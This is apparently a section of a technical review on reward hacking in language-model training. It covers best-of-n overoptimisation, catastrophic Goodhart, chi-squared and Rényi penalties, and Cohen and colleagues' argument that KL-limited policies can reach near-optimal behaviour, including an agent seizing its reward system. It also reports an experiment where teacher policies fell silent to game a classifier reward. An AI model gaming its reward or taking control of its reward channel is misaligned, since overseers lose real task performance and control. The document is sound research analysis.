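In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study how the true reward changes as a developer draws more samples. They replace each response's proxy reward with its rank u, between 0 and 1. Let g(u) be the average true reward of responses with rank u. The average true reward under best-of-n is the integral of g(u) · n·u^(n−1) over u from 0 to 1.

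Suppose g(u) = u − u^100. The true reward follows the proxy closely for most responses, peaks at about the 95th percentile, and then drops to zero at the top. Under best-of-n, the average true reward is n/(n+1) − n/(n+100). This is 0.49 for the reference model, 0.82 at n = 10, 0.49 again at n = 100, and 0.09 at n = 1,000. Going from 10 samples to 100 removes the whole benefit, even though the proxy is misleading only for about the top 5% of responses.

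Their main theorem states that, for any bounded and non-negative true reward, the average either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. That claim is too strong, because the average can turn twice. If g(u) = 1.08u − 1.92u² + u³, the average rises from 0.150 at n = 1 to 0.160 at n = 2, falls to 0.151 at n = 10, and then rises back towards 0.160. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n when g rises to a single peak and then falls, as in the earlier example.

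As n grows, best-of-n concentrates on the highest ranks, so if g slopes downwards there, the average true reward must eventually decline. It approaches the true reward of the highest-ranked responses, which may still be above the reference model's average.

Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing the n at which the average true reward peaks. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of responses with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and finds the n at which the derivative of the average true reward is zero. For g(u) = u − u^100, this gives n = 10. The same approach can set λ in soft best-of-n, whose regret guarantees appeared earlier.

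They also introduce best-of-Poisson, which draws one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra ones, with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring response. When proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence from the original model is within 0.007 nats of that of a tilted policy with the same average proxy reward. It makes no response more than μ + 1 times as likely as the original model does.

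One experiment used 60,000 generated responses to a single summarisation prompt, with the true reward set to fall as the proxy reward rose among the highest-scoring responses. When this affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards.

A more realistic experiment used 44-million-parameter proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. For each of 800 prompts, 12,600 responses were scored. When overoptimisation occurred, choosing n or λ well avoided the decline. Some proxies were misleading from the start, and for those the best choice was the reference model itself.

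The method needs true scores for a calibration set, which a developer could get from human reviewers or a stronger model. The set must include enough of the highest-ranked responses to show the decline. If the calibration set in the g(u) = u − u^100 example contained no responses above the 95th percentile, the proxy would look reliable.

### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large a divergence budget is worth using when the proxy comes from M pairwise comparisons. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. They prove that any policy based on the comparisons satisfies

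gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) })

The KL part of the bound is the square-root law. The other part comes from the limited data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the comparisons give the policy no information about any other responses. The expected best of k normal rewards is at most σ√(2 log k) above the mean, so the bound grows slowly with more data. With M = 300,000 and p = 0.001, the useful budget is at most log(2pM) ≈ 6.4 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that limit by about 2.3 nats.

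Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a √(log M) curve explained 99.2% of the variation, a log M curve 99.0%, and a √M curve 80%. These results clearly show slow growth but barely distinguish the two logarithmic forms. The larger proxies gave stronger support for √(log M).

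The theory predicts that the gain levels off without falling. The proof uses a proxy that equals the expected true reward given the comparisons. Under this proxy, the expected true and proxy rewards are equal for any policy based on the data, so optimising the proxy harder cannot lower the expected true reward. Scarce data alone therefore does not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Their proxies must also have overestimated, on average, the true reward of the responses that optimisation selected.

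The assumption that rewards are independent is strong. A real reward model learns general features, so it can learn something about many other answers from a comparison of two, and the limit may then be too low.

### Human feedback as a channel of limited capacity

More comparisons also may not help if each one carries little information about what people want. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models feedback as communication through a noisy channel. A person has an intention U, forms a judgement H about it, and expresses that judgement as feedback Y. By the data processing inequality, Y carries no more information about U than either step allows. Let C be the resulting limit, in nats, for one piece of feedback.

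To obtain a lower bound on error, Cao considers M equally likely intentions, each with its own correct action. Any other action costs at least a fixed amount c, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how reliably anyone can identify one of M possibilities from limited information, gives

average loss ≥ c · (1 − (C + log 2)/log M)

Suppose there are 1,000 possible intentions, any mistake costs 1, and the feedback is a single yes-or-no answer, so C = log 2. The average loss is then at least 0.80. Reducing it to 0.10 would take at least 5.5 nats (about 8 bits) of feedback about each intention.

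The number of training examples does not appear in this bound, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot overcome it. This conclusion depends on the assumption that every example concerns a new, independent intention and that the system receives only one piece of feedback about each. If the intention stayed the same, ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions could distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities. The bound therefore applies better to a system that must act on one brief signal from a new user than to a developer who collects many judgements about the same values.

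Cao pairs this lower bound with an upper bound on loss from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a trained model can perform on new data than on its training data. With m examples, the upper bound is the training loss plus a penalty of about √(K/(2m)). K is the KL divergence between the distributions over the model's parameters after and before training, not the divergence between response distributions. Cao bounds the average of K by mC plus several other terms. Substituting mC alone gives a penalty of √(C/2), which does not shrink with more data and reaches the maximum possible loss of 1 when C is 2 nats. At the 5.5 nats in the example, the capacity limit gives no useful upper bound.

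The two bounds apply to the same loss only if the training data come from the same artificial mixture of M intentions and the developer uses a specially constructed loss. Cao suggests that once a model has learned what the feedback conveys about people's intentions, further training fits the quirks of the feedback. That would be consistent with reward hacking and with models that flatter their users, but the theorems do not prove that it causes either. The paper reports no experiments, and Cao lists measuring the capacity of real human feedback as future work.

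## Heavy-tailed reward errors and stronger divergences

A KL budget limits the average proxy reward only when that reward has a light upper tail under the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite average under the reference model, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model in KL divergence. Chi-squared and Rényi penalties restrict large likelihood ratios more strictly than KL does, so several methods use them instead of KL or alongside it.

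### How the proxy reward can grow while KL shrinks

Let S(t) be the probability, under the reference model, of a reward above t. Choose a target gain c and a high threshold t. The policy in the proof raises the total probability of responses above t from S(t) to c/t and scales down all other responses equally. It is the two-ratio policy constructed earlier for a harmful event, with "reward above t" as the event. Every response it favours earns more than t, so the average rises by roughly c or more, at a cost of about

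KL ≈ (c/t) · log[ c / (t · S(t)) ]

With an exponential tail, S(t) = exp(−t), the logarithm grows in proportion to t and cancels the factor 1/t. A gain of 10 then requires about 10 nats however high the threshold is. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the number of nats required falls towards zero as t rises.

Suppose S(t) = 1/t², so a reward above 1,000 has a probability of one in a million. Raising that probability to 1% requires a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. The responses above the threshold contribute 0.01 × log 10,000 ≈ 0.092 nats, and the others reduce the total by 0.010. The table repeats the calculation for higher thresholds.

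| Threshold t | Reference probability above t | New probability | KL (nats) | Added to the average, at least | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.01% | 0.003 | 100,000 | 10 billion |

The true gains are about twice the listed minimums, because rewards above t average 2t for this tail. The policy in the last row gains 10,000 times as much as the one in the first row and has less than a twentieth of its KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence equals the square of the listed gain in every row, so raising the threshold doesn't reduce the chi-squared divergence needed for a given gain.

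Kwa and colleagues extend the result from reward distributions to language models. The reward depends only on the finished text, so the policy can multiply each response's probability by one factor if its reward exceeds t and by another if it doesn't. Token-by-token probabilities can always be chosen to produce the resulting distribution.

An example by Zhang and colleagues suggests an easy way to build such a policy. Suppose the reward exceeds x with probability exp(−√x), and a developer returns the best of n responses with probability 1/log n and a single ordinary response otherwise. The KL divergence is below 1 nat for every n, but the average reward rises by about 11 for n = 22,000 and about 21 for n = 485 million.

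If the true reward is light-tailed, its average returns to the reference model's value as the KL divergence goes to zero, as Kwa and colleagues prove for any light-tailed quantity. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward ends up no better than before training. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation fails to improve the true reward, not that it makes the true reward worse.

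The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalised training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence. They are more worried about training with a fixed KL target. In that setting, a policy could adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how extreme those errors are. Once the average proxy reward is large, lowering the quality of ordinary responses reduces the reward only slightly and leaves more of the allowed divergence for more extreme errors.

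### Light-tailed and independent errors

The same paper also shows that if the true reward and the proxy's error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the tilted policy's average true reward grows without limit as λ falls. Tilting multiplies each probability by exp(r*/λ) · exp(e/λ), where r* is the true reward and e is the error. Under independence, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of r*, so the error doesn't reduce the average true reward at any given λ. The tilted policy exists at every λ only if both tails fall faster than any exponential, as normal tails do.

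The error does reduce the gain in true reward from a given divergence. If the true reward and the error are both normal with variance 1, a budget of 10 nats raises the true reward by 3.16, compared with 4.47 for an error-free proxy.

Independence is a strong condition, but an error that averages zero at every level of true reward is not enough. In a counterexample from the paper, the true reward is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Extreme proxy scores then come almost entirely from this middle range, so selecting for ever higher scores does not raise the true reward without limit. The paper gives the limiting average true reward as 0, but it should be 1, because higher true rewards within the middle range make an extreme score more likely.

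The rewind-and-repeat method described earlier, which selects responses by a threshold, also fails under heavy-tailed errors. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the accepted responses returns to its reference value as the threshold rises. The method caps every likelihood ratio at one divided by the acceptance probability, so even a strict cap on these ratios does not ensure that optimisation improves the true reward.

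### Tests on reward models

Whether this matters in practice depends on how heavy the tails of real reward models are. Kwa and colleagues tested a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were ambiguous, with a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution has.

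They also ran an automated search that repeatedly changed tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.2377, compared with an average of −0.3329 for Llama's own responses, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.70. A policy that returned this sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats. Its average reward would rise by only 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.0257. The paper prints a minus sign instead of a plus sign in both formulas, but its numerical results match the corrected versions. With a normally distributed reward, 13.35 nats could raise the average by 5.2 standard deviations, so this exploit gains very little reward for its divergence.

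The tests are reassuring but cover little of the relevant range. A sample of 16,000 responses provides almost no information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and a budget of 9.7 nats is enough to make a one-in-16,000 event certain. The search could examine only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also note that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them.

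If these reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails do not explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error and the true reward are dependent, for example because responses with large positive errors tend to be bad. They conclude that a KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

Strictly, any reward on texts of limited length has a maximum, so these theorems describe a reward whose maximum is too high to matter. A developer can prevent catastrophic Goodhart by clipping rewards to a modest range, but clipping is risky when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, if a trading agent is rewarded on clipped profits, an enormous loss lowers its reward no more than a loss at the clipping limit.

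### From exponential to power reweighting

A KL penalty leads to a policy whose likelihood ratio grows exponentially with the reward. Zhang and colleagues derive the optimal policy under a limit on the Rényi divergence of order α > 1 instead:

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ∝ max( r(x,y) − t, 0 )^(1/(α−1))

The budget determines the threshold t. If the budget is large enough, the policy produces only responses with the highest reward. Otherwise, it gives zero probability to every response with a reward below t, and the likelihood ratio of the rest grows as a power of the reward. For α = 2, which corresponds to the chi-squared divergence, the growth is linear. This slower growth limits the influence of extreme rewards. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation instead, but it removes low-reward responses.

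The table shows how much this changes in the three-response example, where the third response is a persuasive falsehood with a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of −5. It compares the tilted policy at λ = 1 with the chi-squared optimum that has the same KL divergence, 0.49 nats.

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
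| Exponential (KL penalty) | 0.683 | 0.204 | 0.113 | 0.77 | −0.36 |
| Linear (chi-squared penalty) | 0.516 | 0.463 | 0.021 | 0.57 | 0.36 |

The chi-squared optimum makes the falsehood 21 times as likely as under the reference model, compared with 113 times for the tilted policy. Most of its divergence comes from favouring the second response, which is better and much less rare. With further optimisation, the true reward still falls below the reference model's, at a KL divergence of about 2.6 nats, compared with about 0.03 nats under exponential tilting.

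### A reward bound for heavy tails

Zhang and colleagues bound the average reward for sub-Weibull rewards, whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−(x/C)^θ) for some scale C. A value of θ = 2 gives sub-Gaussian tails, θ = 1 gives exponential tails, and any θ below 1 allows heavy tails. Their bound is

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ C · ( 2^(1/θ) · [D_α(π‖π_ref) + K]^(1/θ) + 2 )

where K depends only on α and θ. Any fixed Rényi budget therefore limits the average reward, which a KL budget cannot do for θ below 1. For best-of-n, the bound grows roughly as (log n)^(1/θ).

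The bound shows that the gain is finite but is too loose to predict its size. For θ = ½ and α = 2, K is at least 1.31, so the bound is at least 8.9C even when the two policies are identical and the gain is zero.

It also does not cover power-law tails such as 1/t², which are heavier than any sub-Weibull tail. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, covers many of them. If the tail falls as 1/t^a, a Rényi budget of order α limits the average reward whenever a is greater than α/(α−1). A 1/t² tail therefore needs an order above 2. At order 2, a policy that spreads its increases over many thresholds can still gain without limit, though very slowly. A cap on the largest likelihood ratio limits the average reward whenever the reference policy's average is finite.

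### Training with artificially heavy tails

Zhang and colleagues tested these penalties with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The proxy was a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, and a stronger 1.7-billion-parameter model provided the "gold" scores for evaluation. Reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary responses, so the researchers induced heavy tails by raising each score's absolute value to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. At a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but the ranking of responses stays the same.

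With a KL penalty and stretched rewards, the proxy score generally kept rising while the gold score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold score typically rose and levelled off. Adding random heavy-tailed noise to the reward, instead of stretching it, gave the same pattern.

These runs do not isolate the effect of the divergence's form. The penalty coefficient was 1 throughout, and a Rényi divergence of higher order is never smaller than one of lower order, so the higher-order penalties were also stronger. Raising the coefficient on KL might have produced some of the same improvement.

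In another experiment, the heavy tails came from an attack on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The policy's response tokens went directly into this model without the prompt, so the policy could learn meaningless token sequences that scored highly. A separate reward model scored the decoded text. Under a KL penalty, the attacked model's score kept rising after the separate model's score started to fall. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, both scores rose and then levelled off, and extreme rewards were less common, especially at order 4. The setup deliberately gave the attacked model inputs it would not normally receive, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such tails.

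### Why chi-squared suits reward errors

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a more direct reason to use chi-squared. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward on behaviour they have seen. They therefore call a proxy correlated if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive under the reference model. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower average true reward than the reference model.

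In one of their simulations, the proxy is the average speed of traffic and the true reward depends on commuting time. The two correlate under normal driving, but the optimised policy blocks motorway on-ramps, so other traffic moves faster while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Their main theorem, written here for single responses, is

(E_π[r*] − E_ref[r*]) / σ_r* ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (E_π[r] − E_ref[r]) / σ_r − √( (1−ρ²) · χ²(π‖π_ref) ) ]

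where σ_r and σ_r* are the ordinary standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference model. To see why it holds, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the average of that error by at most √((1−ρ²)χ²), and the rest of the proxy's gain must come from the true reward. No assumption about tails is necessary beyond finite variances.

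In the three-response example, ρ is 0.56. For the chi-squared policy in the table above, the theorem guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.14, and it actually rises by 0.26. For the tilted policy with the same KL divergence, the theorem allows a fall of up to 0.58, and the actual fall is 0.45.

As long as the threshold t is below every reward, the likelihood ratio of the chi-squared optimum is a linear function of the proxy reward. Measured in standard deviations, its gain in true reward is then exactly ρ times its gain in proxy reward. Overoptimisation therefore cannot begin until the budget is large enough to give some responses zero probability, which in the example happens at a chi-squared divergence of about 10.5.

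The main practical difficulty is estimating ρ. The first two responses have identical proxy and true rewards, so a sample that misses the falsehood gives an estimated correlation of 1. The developer would then conclude that no penalty is needed.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. Without a penalty, the median true reward over five runs fell from 16.37 to 9.16. At the best coefficient for each penalty, it rose to 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared. This difference is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. Chi-squared performed well over a wider range of coefficients than KL, which is useful when a developer cannot measure the true reward to choose a coefficient.

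They also tested agents that act over many steps, where small changes in each action can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin treatment, penalties on the actions alone gave worse results than the reference policy. Penalties on the combinations of states and actions the agent reached gave much better results, and KL did nearly as well as chi-squared. Including states in the penalty mattered more there than the choice of divergence.

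### Chi-squared preference optimisation

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* applies the same idea to training directly on human comparisons. DPO treats λ · log L as the reward of a response, where L is its likelihood ratio, and fits the policy so that preferred responses have higher rewards. Chi-squared preference optimisation replaces λ · log L with λ · (L + log L), which is equivalent to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. It also clips extreme differences in reward between responses. The KL part keeps every response's probability positive, which the method needs to recover rewards from probabilities.

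If the rewards span a range R, the optimal policy under the combined penalty has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 + R/λ, compared with exp(R/λ) under KL alone. With R = 1 and λ = 0.1, these bounds are 11 and about 22,000.

The paper's guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. With m comparisons and a suitable λ, the trained policy's average true reward falls short of π*'s by at most a constant times

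√( C · log(N/δ) / m ), where C = 1 + χ²(π*‖π_ref)

with probability at least 1 − δ. N is the number of candidate policies, which must include the optimum of the penalised objective. C measures coverage, meaning how well responses from the reference model represent those of π*. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to C, so the guarantee is useful only for policies that the reference model covers well. DPO's guarantees instead depend on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, even when π* itself is well covered. The constant grows exponentially with R, and the guarantee assumes that people choose between responses according to the formula in the report's first section. The paper proves that under more general preferences, no method can achieve a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of the best policy.

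An example from the paper compares the KL penalty with the combined penalty. The reference model gives a safe response probability ½, two rare responses probability 1/(2m) each, and worthless responses the rest. The safe response has a reward of ½, one rare response has a reward of 1, and the other has a reward of 0. The m comparisons may well include neither rare response, so training can mistake one for the other. When this happens with m = 1,000 and λ = 0.072, the KL-penalised policy returns the worthless rare response 50% of the time, compared with 0.4% under the combined penalty. Raising λ to 0.15 reduces the KL-penalised policy's rate to 2.6%, but its average reward is still about 0.03 below the safe response's. With the combined penalty at λ = 0.072, the shortfall is only 0.005.

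In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o compared each method's summaries with a baseline. The table gives the win rates, averaged over three runs.

| λ | Passes over the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
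| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods perform about equally well at the usual setting (first row), but the chi-squared method is much more robust to long training and weak penalties. It also stays much closer to the reference model in KL at the same λ, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of a different penalty from that of a stronger one.

### The cost of a stricter penalty

Like a KL budget, a chi-squared budget limits harmful and useful behaviour equally when they are equally rare, but it limits rare behaviour much more tightly than a KL budget does. Making an event of probability p certain requires a chi-squared divergence of 1/p − 1, so a budget of 100 is enough for a model to always use a skill that the reference model uses 1% of the time. The same budget can raise the frequency of a one-in-a-million skill to only 1%.

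*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) studies this trade-off for methods that select among sampled responses. Exponential weights, as in soft best-of-n, strongly favour the highest scores and risk reward hacking. Linear weights are safer but may not reflect real differences in quality. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a response with reward r has weight 1 + r/λ. A response scoring 1.0 is then at most about 11% more likely to be chosen than one scoring 0.9, however small λ is. With exponential weights and λ = 0.01, the higher-scoring response is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. The linear rule lacks the threshold t in the optimum derived by Zhang and colleagues, so some of its weak preference for higher scores comes from this simplification rather than from the chi-squared penalty.

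Best-of-Tails chooses a rule between these extremes for each prompt, based on how the proxy rewards are distributed near their maximum. It moves towards linear weights when the tail is "heavy", which in this paper means that many responses score close to the maximum of a bounded reward. This is almost the opposite of the usual meaning. For example, 40% of responses score within 0.01 of the maximum at a tail index of 5, while only one in a thousand scores above 0.5 at an index of 0.1. In the paper's test on general instructions, an index of 0.1 put the rule halfway between exponential and linear weights, and lower values moved it towards exponential weights.

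The researchers tested the method on mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with up to 1,024 responses per prompt. Ordinary and soft best-of-n typically improved at first, then got worse as the number of responses grew. Linear weighting avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally avoided the decline too and reached a higher true reward than linear weighting.

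The method uses only proxy scores, so it cannot distinguish a cluster of high scores caused by good answers from one caused by a shared error. Hsu and colleagues also warn that their tail estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 responses and can be inaccurate when the reward distribution has several peaks.

A penalty weak enough for rare skills to emerge also removes protection against rare harmful responses. Under the combined chi-squared and KL penalty, no likelihood ratio can exceed 1 + R/λ, so raising a one-in-a-million skill to 50% requires λ to be at most about R/500,000. At that setting, the cap would also allow a one-in-a-million harmful response to reach 50% if its proxy reward were high enough.

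## When the reference model only imitates a trusted source

Every bound so far measures distance from the reference model. Developers may have good reason to trust the people who produced the training data, but the reference model only predicts what those people would do. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy can stay close to such a model without staying close to the people it imitates, and that the problem is worst in situations unlike any in the data.

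### KL has no triangle inequality

Suppose a trusted person, whose distribution over actions is τ, never takes a certain action. A reference model π_ref trained to imitate that person gives the action a probability of 1% and keeps the person's relative probabilities for all other actions. KL(τ‖π_ref) is then −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the model is a very good imitation. If the aligned policy π is an exact copy of the reference model, KL(π‖π_ref) is zero, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite because π sometimes takes an action that has zero probability under τ.

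Cohen and colleagues give this example using biased coins. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which for ordinary distances guarantees that two points close to a third are also close to each other. The policy and the person can both be as close as we like to the reference model while the policy's divergence from the person is infinite.

Training a model to predict human text lowers KL(τ‖π_ref), which heavily penalises the model for ruling out something people do but barely penalises it for leaving a little probability on things people never do. A safety argument needs a limit on the divergence in the other direction, KL(π‖τ), and optimisation can exploit the leftover probability. A policy allowed 1 nat of divergence from the reference model can raise the probability of the action in the example from 1% to 36%.

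### Description length

Leftover probability is most dangerous when it falls on behaviour that earns a high reward. Cohen and colleagues use description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, to estimate how much probability an ideal imitator must leave on such behaviour. The description length K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a short description, while a typical string of a million coin flips has none much shorter than itself. For an event, K is the length of the shortest program that checks whether the event has happened.

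The ideal imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable way of choosing the next action. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so every program starts with some weight and shorter programs start with more. As the imitator observes human actions, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program assigned to those actions. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

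### The cost of switching to a near-optimal policy

The main theorem concerns an event E that happens for the first time, such as the arrival of a new kind of message. Let U be the function that scores the agent's history, for example by adding up its rewards. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program in the imitator's mixture and add an instruction to run as before until E happens, then search for a policy with a near-maximal score under U and follow it.
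2. The addition takes at most Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d bits, where c is a number that tells the search when to stop and d is a fixed amount of code for the search itself. The modified program therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight.
3. The original and modified programs make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of earlier data changes their relative weights.
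4. Because this works for every program, the modified programs together have at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the total weight when E happens. From then on, the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times its probability under the near-optimal policy.

Writing π* for the near-optimal policy, the result in nats is

KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ Δ · log 2

The published theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit. An optimiser with a budget of Δ · log 2 nats can reach a near-maximal score, as judged by the ideal imitator's predictions of the environment. Cohen and colleagues consider cases where the reward is flawed and a near-maximal score is a sign of danger. For example, an agent might get the maximum reward by taking control of the system that issues it.

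The limit does not depend on how safely the trusted person behaves, and it does not grow as the policy runs longer. The policy can also copy the reference model until a suitable event occurs, and copying uses none of its budget.

How much this matters depends on the size of Δ. Cohen and colleagues describe d as small, roughly the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditions, but they don't estimate it. A budget of 20 nats corresponds to 29 bits, which is far too few to write a search program. If the added code took 500 bytes, or 4,000 bits, the limit would be about 2,770 nats. The theorem therefore has little bearing on budgets of 10 or 20 nats. It is more relevant to a long-running agent whose allowed divergence adds up over time.

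The danger also requires an optimiser. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator on its own would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be easy to tell apart from a person, and thus a poor imitation. This is compatible with the theorem, because a weight of 2^−Δ is negligible when a developer only samples from the imitator, but training for reward can amplify it.

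### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of training data does not appear in the limit. More data helps only because, after a long history, most events with short descriptions have already happened, so a new event tends to need a longer description. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

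The proof uses events of the form "the history is now T steps long", each of which happens only once. Even a very large T can have a short description. For example, there is always a power of two between t and 2t, and its exponent is enough to specify it. The exponent is 30 near a billion steps, which takes five binary digits to write, and 60 near a billion billion steps, which takes six. A billion times as much data therefore adds only about one bit to the description, or 0.7 nats to the budget that a developer could safely allow.

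Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Laplace's rule of succession, a much simpler predictor, has a similar weakness. It gives a probability of 1/(n+2) to an action that has not occurred in n similar situations. Making that action certain requires a KL divergence of log(n+2) nats from the predictor, which is 13.8 after a million observations and 16.1 after ten million. In a new kind of situation, n is zero and the required divergence is only 0.7 nats.

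### Whether another divergence would help

Limiting total variation would be worse than limiting KL, even if the reference model were a perfect copy of the trusted person. A policy that maximises reward under a total-variation limit raises the probability of reward-maximising actions only, because total variation counts every unit of probability moved equally, wherever it ends up. If a policy has moved some probability to a second-best action, it can move the same amount to the best action instead and get more reward without increasing the total variation. With KL, the penalty for moving a given amount of probability to an action grows without limit as the action's probability under the reference model approaches zero.

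The stricter divergences in the previous section do not remove the problem either. The proof bounds the likelihood ratio of every action sequence by 2^Δ, so the log of the largest ratio has the same upper bound as the KL divergence. To exclude the near-optimal policy, a developer would have to cap the ratio below 2^Δ without knowing Δ. The cap would also limit how far the policy departs from the imitator rather than from the person.

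### What the teacher experiment tests

The experiment with Mixtral tested for the same effect in a real language model by rewarding a teacher policy for positive replies from a simulated student. Each transcript was 256 tokens long. A small classifier scored every student reply from 0 to 1, giving about 0.5 to an empty one.

When the researchers trained with the usual KL penalty, a weak penalty failed to constrain the policy once it had found a high-reward strategy, and a stronger one kept it from learning to earn much reward. They therefore built a KL budget into the policy itself, with the network choosing at each token what fraction of its remaining budget to use. They trained three policies with a total budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, then discarded one of the 10-nat policies because it had earned much less reward than the others.

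As described earlier, the policies gradually fell silent. The 20-nat policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the transcript and so earned more rewards. GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimised teacher, with margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Less optimised teacher | More optimised teacher | Less optimised judged better | Less optimised judged more complex or unpredictable |
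|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Reference model | 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats | 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The researchers also doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens without changing the total budget. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, although the average divergence per token had halved.

Cohen and colleagues argue that these policies moved further from the human data than from Mixtral. They think it implausible that even 1 in 22,026 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is trying to talk. That is the smallest share that a divergence of 10 nats could turn into a certainty. Their guess is reasonable, but they did not test it, and the 10-nat policy was not always silent. If it were silent in half of its conversations, a reference probability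 of 1 in 22,026 would account for only 4.3 nats.

The experiment supports the argument's claims that a predictive model leaves usable probability on simple behaviour and that training for reward can find that behaviour. It does not test whether near-optimal policies have short descriptions in general, since silence is simple, but not because it is the result of a search for the highest reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe both the reference model and the training as too weak to show the full effect.

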